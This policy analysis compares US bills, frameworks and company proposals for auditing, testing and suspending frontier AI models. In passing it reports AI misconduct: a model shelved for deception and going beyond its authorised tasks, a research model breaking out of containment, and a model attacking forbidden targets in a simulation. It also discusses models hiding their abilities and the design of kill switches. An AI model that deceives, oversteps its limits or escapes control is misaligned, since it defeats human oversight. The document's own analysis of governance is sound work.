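The bill's deadlines show how far the first objection holds. If the act became law on 1 July 2027, section 9 would apply at once. The Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. Once the first IVO with room for clients was licensed, very large developers would have a year to retain one. If that licence came in July 2028, Dunmore could wait until July 2029, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. For about two and a half years, no licensed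 auditor would have to judge whether Dunmore's safeguards were adequate, and no state could fill the gap.

The gap for compliance audits would be much shorter. Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, and under this timetable the federal one would begin by July 2028. The objection is therefore fairly weak for compliance audits, though it is strong for the more valuable kind. Congress could address it by letting state laws stand until the federal system was running.

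The third objection also has some basis in the text. The definition of incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not clearly limited to catastrophic ones. A state law requiring the developer of a medical AI model to report injuries to patients might fall within that definition. King replies that the bill generally leaves states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI, and a court might agree that this was the intention. Adding the word "catastrophic" to the definition would be safer.

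### Arguments over the bill's design

Some members of Congress object to using private auditors. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government reviews and says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances is hard to answer for weapons-related tests, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret.

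Explaining the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technology as the AI companies. King adds that competition would attract talented people from AI companies, insurers and government institutes. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which licensed private regulators would compete to meet goals that the government sets.

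Competition could also weaken the audits, because the developer is the customer and a thorough auditor is often slower and more expensive than a lenient one. King says that no developer wants an auditor known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. The threat of losing a licence discourages lenient audits, but only if the Under Secretary's staff can recognise shoddy work. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that the government has its own expertise.

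The bill would let an IVO subcontract specialised work to ease the shortage of auditors, but the IVO would remain responsible for the result. This resembles the lead-auditor model that Brundage and colleagues proposed, and it makes sense for perhaps half a dozen very large clients. Subcontracting doesn't solve the problem that few people anywhere can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

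Supporters also like the bill's flexibility. Each IVO would propose its own methods, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary could revise, and the bill lists no required tests. King thinks any technical standards in the statute would soon be out of date, and the speed with which models have overtaken tests in 2026 supports his view. But this flexibility means two IVOs could judge two similar companies differently, at least until the Under Secretary's rules became detailed.

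The computing threshold is the least flexible part. King would let the Under Secretary lower it as well as raise it, and would cover models that score high enough on approved tests of dangerous abilities. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended the focus on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible because a test-based threshold would add a company only if its model was dangerous.

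Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that another cosponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add a rule on containment after the Hugging Face incident and hoped a committee would amend the bill at a markup session in September. The bill as introduced would require companies to report a break-out and protect their model weights from theft, but it sets no specific standard for the environments in which they test their models. An IVO could criticise a badly sealed environment, but probably only after Dunmore had used it.

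The bill also lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, as any member of the public could, but the bill would not stop their employer from dismissing them for it. Auditors depend on staff to speak candidly, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October shows why staff may hesitate to do so. Restoring the draft's protections would be one of the easiest ways to improve the audits.

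### Trahan's revision of November 2026

After the midterm elections gave Democrats control of the next House, Trahan began rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a section-by-section summary of the revised bill, which changes section 9(b) to floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text was still unpublished.

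Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would also widen the reporting of safety incidents. Under it, developers would have to disclose any work on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors with little human involvement, and auditors would have to examine that work. The July bill already requires IVOs to consider internal use, but it has no specific rules for AI that does AI research. Auditors would have to find out how much of this research the AI does, who checks the results and who can stop it. Without the text of the new version, outsiders can't tell what level of AI involvement would trigger these requirements, or whether they would apply to a company like Larkfield.

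Floor preemption would remove much of the objection about the gap before licensed audits begin, because stricter state audit laws could stay in force. It would also raise the question of what counts as stricter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia's failed Utah bill gave large developers 15 days to report a safety incident, which is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours. But it gave whistleblowers a right to sue, which the July bill does not. A court would have to decide whether to compare such laws rule by rule or as a whole, and that choice could determine which of them survived.

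Technology companies would get less from the revised bill. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the December debate that industry wants one national standard. According to Keith, Schruers argued that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. That argument is weaker here than for most AI laws because the audit duties would apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. He said that if the federal law were strong enough, courts could settle direct conflicts under the ordinary rules.

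Obernolte had not signed on to any of Trahan's changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, and she may go ahead without him. His known position is still the July bill, which he introduced with the emergency power, the licensed auditors and the narrower limit on states. His office presented that bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Floor preemption would give up most of that uniformity. In September, according to Saxena, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December on a package that included the bill. A Democratic House could pass Trahan's version without him, but she would lose the Republican co-author who made the bill bipartisan. Her version would also still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

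## Which proposals would let the government hold back a model?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model only in an emergency. At least one other bill in Congress would go further by making developers wait while a federal agency examined each new model. Several other plans would give officials or judges some power over releases, but they exist only as outlines, reported negotiations or company proposals, and their details could change a great deal before any vote in Congress.

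### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to any model the bill covers before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to give the agency information about the model's training, their own safety tests and their release plans. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

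The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have full access to the model, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The NSA is a natural choice for the cyber work but a less obvious one for biology. Its staff hold the security clearances that Gottheimer says private testers lack. The agency also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might want to use a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, even though it would have to report that ability as a danger. Congress could reduce that conflict by limiting what the agency may do with the models it receives.

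This list of dangers does not include models that escape their developers' control. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was deceptive and went beyond its authorised tasks, and it is unclear whether the NSA would have had grounds to object to either fault. A review before release would also have missed the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Each review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30. The NSA could then make recommendations, which the developer would generally have to carry out before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

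Suppose the bill has become law, and Dunmore, the invented very large developer from the previous section, gives the NSA everything it needs on 1 March. If the clock starts that day, the first deadline is 31 March and the extended one is 30 April. Dunmore's release date then depends on what the NSA does:

| What the NSA does | What Dunmore has to do | Earliest release |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes on 20 March with no recommendations | Nothing | 20 March |
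| Finishes on 31 March and recommends a stronger filter against hacking requests | Build the filter, which takes two weeks | 14 April |
| Extends the review, then makes the same recommendation on 30 April | Build the filter | 14 May |
| Extends the review and misses the second deadline | Nothing | 1 May |

In the last case, Dunmore releases its model without the filter and two weeks earlier than if the NSA had finished on time, so a company in its position would have a reason to answer the agency's questions slowly. The Commerce Department's rules could remove most of that incentive by pausing the countdown to the NSA's deadline whenever a developer is late with information.

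Still, without a deadline, an understaffed agency could keep a model off the market indefinitely by doing nothing, and the company would have no decision to challenge. Thirty days is also generous by current standards, since Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. But the NSA would need enough staff to use the time. If five developers each submitted one model or major modification every three months, the agency would receive 20 a year. If every review took the full 60 days, about three would be under way at any time.

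The definition of "substantial modification" would matter nearly as much as the deadline. In July, Dunmore might connect its model to a tool that scans computer networks for weaknesses. If that counted as substantial, the company would have to wait for another review. A definition that covered every small update would delay repairs as well as new features, but one that was too narrow would let a company submit a weak version and improve it after the NSA had finished its review.

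Rep. Josh Gottheimer's bill would require companies to do what the Trump administration's June order only invites them to do. *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), which his office released the day of the order, said the order's voluntary approach "lacks real teeth".

### The Senate negotiations

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating a separate bill in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed the terms from Reuters, whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. The senators had published no text by 14 September, so the terms are only what these sources described at one stage of the talks.

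By those accounts, the government could block the release of certain advanced models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have. The bill would also override state AI laws. Because the company would have to sue, its model would presumably stay off the market during the case unless a judge suspended the government's decision. If the government had to sue first, any delay would put the government at a disadvantage instead.

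Developers would also have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. In Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Senate aide and a lobbyist said the senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of these steps.

A duty of care is flexible because it doesn't list the steps a developer must take. The FRONTIER Act sets no specific standard for test environments, for example, but a developer that tested a hacking agent in a badly sealed one might still breach a duty of care. But a company can't be sure in advance what counts as reasonable. Courts usually decide this by comparing a company with careful competitors, which is difficult when only a handful of companies develop frontier models and all of them are still learning.

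The main disagreement was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said he was working on biological and nuclear risks and later told reporters he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). He may have meant private evaluators, though the phrase could also refer to courts.

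The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI bill. Lau and colleagues' post-election count indicates that Democrats will take over the Senate in January. If they do, Thune and Cruz will lose control of its agenda, and anything the three senators agreed in September may have to be renegotiated with Republicans in a weaker position.

### Cantwell's framework

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took no part in Thune's talks. On 7 October she released her own six-point framework, which sets out principles but contains no legislative text. A committee aide told Roll Call that it could lead to more than one bill. Cantwell chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025 and could become chair again in January.

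Her plan starts by setting the standard, a step most other proposals leave until later. NIST would write federal standards for models capable of causing catastrophic harm, covering weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and agents that break out of secure test environments. Systems that showed dangerous abilities, or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls, would get closer review. The standards would also have to address open-source models.

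Government experts and private groups would then test the models continuously. The aide suggested dividing the work by subject. Officials with national security expertise might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while private testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators. Cantwell had earlier stressed the government's role, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* quotes her argument for involving the national laboratories and specialists in cybersecurity and biodefence.

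According to MeriTalk, independent auditors would verify that developers meet the federal safeguards before releasing a model. Developers would have to give the auditors the access they need. Of the proposals before Congress, this comes closest to a pre-deployment audit, in which an outsider checks the company against a public standard before customers get the model.

But the framework does not specify what would happen to a company that failed its audit. The aide said enforcement would be worked out as the framework became a bill, and might include civil or criminal penalties depending on the violation. Those penalties would discourage a company from releasing a model that had failed, but the government might still have no power to block the release. A fine of $1 million a day, the amount in the FRONTIER Act for breaking a safety framework, would come to $30 million in the first month, and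 a company that expected to earn far more from an early launch might decide to pay it.

The plan would also depend on NIST producing good standards quickly. Its testing centre, CAISI, is small, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk of loss of control. Audits might not start for years if they had to wait for finished standards, but without those standards auditors would have to decide for themselves what was safe enough. Congress could avoid some of the delay by starting with cyber and biological risks, where tests already exist, and adding other risks later.

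Cantwell's position has changed considerably since earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The bill would have made NIST's centre permanent and required it to develop voluntary testing standards.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

On 19 November, the day Trahan released her revised summary of the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes duties to maintain safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about frontier models, with civil penalties for violations. States could adopt stricter rules.

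In announcing the bill, its sponsors did not say that a company must wait for outside reviewers to finish before releasing a model. Maloy said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check that work. A law could meet this description by requiring a company to publish its evidence on launch day and have someone review it later.

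The clearest power to stop a model is what Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority", for use when a model poses a serious and immediate danger. The announcement includes a promise of due process but does not name the official who would hold this authority. Beyer said the sponsors were still collecting experts' comments on the text and working with the relevant committees.

In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The department could order them to act against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence,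 according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Requiring a working off switch is useful whoever gives the order, because an order to suspend a model has little effect if the company can't carry it out. But the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary the only official who could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to decide which department was in charge before it could pass both bills.

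### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. Both companies want outsiders to examine frontier models and the federal government to have a stronger role, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The evaluators would study the model's abilities, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains with them in place. They could recommend improvements but not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could deploy without penalty.

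Under this plan, CAISI could tell Dunmore that its new model gives real help with biological weapons, and Dunmore could publish the finding, explain why it disagrees and release the model the same day. The publicity would put considerable pressure on the company. Business customers might refuse the product, and anyone harmed could show in court that Dunmore had known of the danger. OpenAI says the law should not give developers a blanket shield from liability for severe harm. This pressure may be enough for a moderately risky model, but a lawsuit afterwards is a poor substitute for stopping the release of a model that could help kill thousands of people.

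Under the blueprint's separate rule for government purchases, federal agencies could use only frontier systems that had been through a recognised safety evaluation. This would give companies another reason to take part, but a model with a bad result could still qualify because the rule requires only that it be evaluated.

Under OpenAI's plan, a private auditor would also examine each large developer's compliance every year. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically study matters that a test at release can miss, including internal use of powerful models and progress towards AI that improves itself. These assessments are the most valuable part of the plan, because so much of the trouble in 2026 began inside the companies. The findings would go to CAISI to inform policy, but the plan gives CAISI no power to act on them.

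Khan's (2026) commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines the plan clause by clause. She argues that the evaluation would bind companies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It would introduce the requirement only once CAISI has enough expertise, and it proposes giving the centre permanent funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers.

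Khan worries more that Congress would override state laws before the federal system worked. Congress can override them in a single vote, but building tests for loss of control and self-improvement would take years. OpenAI's proposal would displace state laws on the same risks once the "comprehensive federal framework" is in place. This could leave the same gap if the framework counts as in place when it is passed rather than when it is working.

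She also questions the plan to create a new market of private assessors. She thinks a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine. Her argument is persuasive for national security tests, but less so for reviews of company records and management, where existing audit firms have more experience than the government.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

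Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published one that would give the government more power. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a federal power to "block or deter" releases that could well lead to catastrophe, along with safeguards against misuse of that power.

The accompanying framework, from Anthropic (2026), would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A company would also have to pass one of two yearly tests: AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research and development spending above $1 billion. The spending test would cover Larkfield, the invented company that escapes most of the FRONTIER Act's duties because it has nothing to sell yet.

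Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted version, access to the most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. It would publish its own view of whether the report was sound, including whether the company had redacted too much. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. This would address that problem much better than the FRONTIER Act does.

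Anthropic offers several options for enforcement instead of recommending one. Under the main option, a federal agency could act in four situations:

- the company had not completed and published the required documents and evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

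The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Suppose Dunmore releases a model in March after giving its evaluator only two days. The agency could hold back Dunmore's next model until the company had arranged a proper evaluation, but it would not normally make Dunmore withdraw the March model. The threat of a ban would be strong for a company that releases new models every few months, but the ban would take effect only after the poorly evaluated model had been released.

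One suggested safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would prevent an official from inventing a danger to punish a company, but it would also prevent the agency from acting if, for example, it had secret intelligence that terrorists were using a model and the evaluator had found nothing wrong. The agency's decisions would depend almost entirely on the evaluator's judgment, so it would matter greatly who chose and paid the evaluator.

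In October, Anthropic turned some of these options into a draft bill and showed it to people in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, citing Politico, that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

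The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. for an order suspending the model. Neither it nor any other department or official could suspend a model on its own. Evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would protect whistleblowers and would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

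The harm thresholds are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, so the main difference is that a judge would consider the evidence before a suspension instead of weeks after it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. As reported, the draft is also weaker than Anthropic's own June framework in one respect, because the framework would have let the agency act against a company whose evaluation was missing or inadequate without proving that a disaster was imminent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals.

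Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose, and each plan suits the company that proposed it. OpenAI's would leave the final decision with developers. Anthropic's would put a judge between the company and an administration that barred it from Pentagon work in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. Those interests are a reason to read the plans carefully, but not to dismiss them, since Anthropic's plan would still give the government a power over the company's products that no federal AI law now provides.

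### Should an agency, a court or the company decide?

The table puts the four comparison questions to each plan, with the FRONTIER Act included for reference.

| Proposal and status | Who examines | At what moment | Against what standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (introduced bill) | The NSA | Before release and after substantial modifications | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | The NSA in effect, until its deadline passes |
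| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks (as reported in September, no text) | In dispute | Not settled | A duty of care | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| Cantwell framework (principles) | Government testers, private testers and independent auditors | Before release and continuously | NIST standards, not yet written | Not settled |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | An outside reviewer | Possibly before wide use | Federal safety requirements | The government, in an emergency |
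| OpenAI blueprint (company proposal) | CAISI, plus private auditors and assessors | Before release, yearly and periodically | Standards that CAISI would develop | The company |
| Anthropic draft bill (company proposal) | Registered private evaluators | Periodically | For a suspension, imminent harm above the thresholds | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced bill) | Private auditors, some of them licensed | Yearly, or at least every six months | The company's framework, and benefits against catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

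None of these plans would give a private auditor a veto. The argument for private examiners is mainly about skill. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defended the licensed auditors in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, arguing that reliable tests do not exist yet and someone has to develop them fast. That is a fair reason to let private experts do the testing, but not to let them or their clients make the final decision. Even under that draft, according to the article, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that an auditor found too dangerous.

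Leaving the decision with the company has advantages. Companies know their own models best, can act within hours and have sometimes acted against their commercial interest, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company gains most of the profit from a release and bears only part of the harm if something goes badly wrong. It also has to worry that a rival will release first, so voluntary restraint is least reliable in a close race, when the public would need it most.

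An agency can act almost as fast as a company, use secret intelligence and compare several developers. But officials may use the power badly, a risk illustrated in June 2026, when the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Access to the two models stopped on 12 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). In a separate dispute, a judge found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

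In June, officials took two models off the market without a law giving them the power to block models. That gives people who distrust the government a reason to support such a law, although some of them oppose granting it any such power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes an administration turning to increasingly drastic tools with no coherent strategy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to pause or prohibit a deployment. A statute with a stated test, a time limit and a right to go to court would constrain officials more than they are constrained now, provided that it also stopped them from using export controls to get around it.

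Requiring a judge's order offers the best protection against political misuse, but judges are not experts in AI, and the evidence available before a release may not satisfy them. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets in a simulation was a serious warning, but the Commerce Department would have struggled to use it to prove that a billion-dollar loss was imminent, so under Anthropic's draft the model would very probably have gone on sale. A judge also could not act if the department ignored a warning and never asked for an order.

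The most sensible arrangement is probably to let an agency order a short suspension, which would end automatically unless a judge confirmed it. Anthropic's June framework included this as an option for imminent risks. The agency could act within a day, and a company facing a baseless order would wait perhaps two weeks for a hearing, instead of the six weeks possible under the FRONTIER Act. To deal with officials who don't act, Congress could require the agency to answer every warning from an evaluator in writing within a few days and send the answer to the relevant committees.

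The value of holding back a model before release also depends on how the company distributes it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it later, as Anthropic did in June, so a fast emergency power would prevent much of the harm even without a review before every launch. But nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. The government's last real chance to act on such a model comes before release, which makes a mandatory review like the one in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill much easier to justify.

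## What has the Trump administration accepted and refused?

The Trump administration has accepted government testing and private audits of frontier models when companies agree to them, but has refused to make either compulsory. American companies therefore have no federal duty to let anyone examine a model before release. The government can still force a model off the market without publishing its reasons, and in June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

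### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The administration sped up its work on AI policy after April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials considered much stricter rules than they adopted. An early, unsigned draft of the executive order would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for that draft at the last minute. He said he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and worried that it would hurt the United States in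 competing with China, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly told him in person that he objected to the draft.

Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for government access. The joint leads are the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. NIST, the parent of CAISI, has only a consulting role.

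A model falls under the order if the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides that its hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, this one is based on what a model can do, but it covers only one danger. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help design a virus or routinely deceived its developer. Sacks wrote that the framework should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order contains no such limit, and the threshold is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it is set that high.

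A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. That release can come well before the public one, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Suppose Dunmore, the invented developer from earlier sections, plans to release a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's access could run from 1 September to 1 October, ending a month before the public launch. The partners could then spend October repairing any weaknesses they find in their systems with the model.

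Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could complete the review alongside their other preparations, without delaying a release. That makes them more likely to take part, but it also means the government has to work to the company's timetable. The order doesn't require a company to wait for the results or act on them. Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their own test results. Access to the model itself is more useful, but under Trump's order the government gets it only if the company agrees.

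The government could also abuse its role in choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable, and the order sets no public criteria for who receives it.

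Opponents of regulation most often cite section 3(c), which says that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause does not ban such requirements, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Within ten days, the Commerce Department had used some of that authority against Anthropic.

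### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

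Anthropic described an "export controls directive" that cited "national security authorities", but the government had not made the text or its exact legal basis public when lawyers examined the case in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the government's use of export controls on frontier models and advised developers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

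Two weeks later the administration began allowing releases in stages. On 26 June Anthropic announced that it had approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. A few hours earlier OpenAI had said it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June.

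The government acted quickly without an audit law, but export controls are poorly suited to removing a dangerous model from the market. They restrict who may use a model and have little to do with whether it is safe, so a company could comply fully without fixing anything. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, it could have kept selling the same models to Americans, including any who wanted to use them for crime.

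The suspension lasted 18 days, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45, so an audit law would not necessarily have been more lenient. But the Act would entitle the company to a hearing and written reasons before an order became final. Anthropic, which favours a federal power of this kind, wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An independent audit could have supplied some of those facts and given the company something specific to dispute or fix.

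The suspension also makes it harder to accept that OpenAI's agreement was "voluntary". OpenAI received its request while its main rival's best models were still under restriction. It may have agreed for good reasons of its own, but it had just seen that the government could restrict a developer's models.

### The unpublished testing framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the final version with a larger group of companies. Those that attended agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported, but smaller AI companies objected to the secrecy. Developers that weren't invited could not tell how the review worked or how to prepare for it.

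According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. These are sensible protections against leaks, similar to those Brundage and colleagues recommend for private auditors. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. The leaked details don't cover what the government tests for beyond hacking, or what it does when it finds a problem.

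Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release and called the review productive. The process was voluntary, "but we of course did it," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

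The White House has no plans to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

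The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train on published questions and attackers might learn from them. It has much less reason to hide the procedure. Disclosing which companies take part, how long reviews last and whether the government makes recommendations would not help attackers. Britain's AISI has published results from its tests of GPT-6 Astra, including an unflattering one, while the White House has not even published the rules of its own review.

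### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI tests models under separate agreements that predate the June order. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The new agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. Developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

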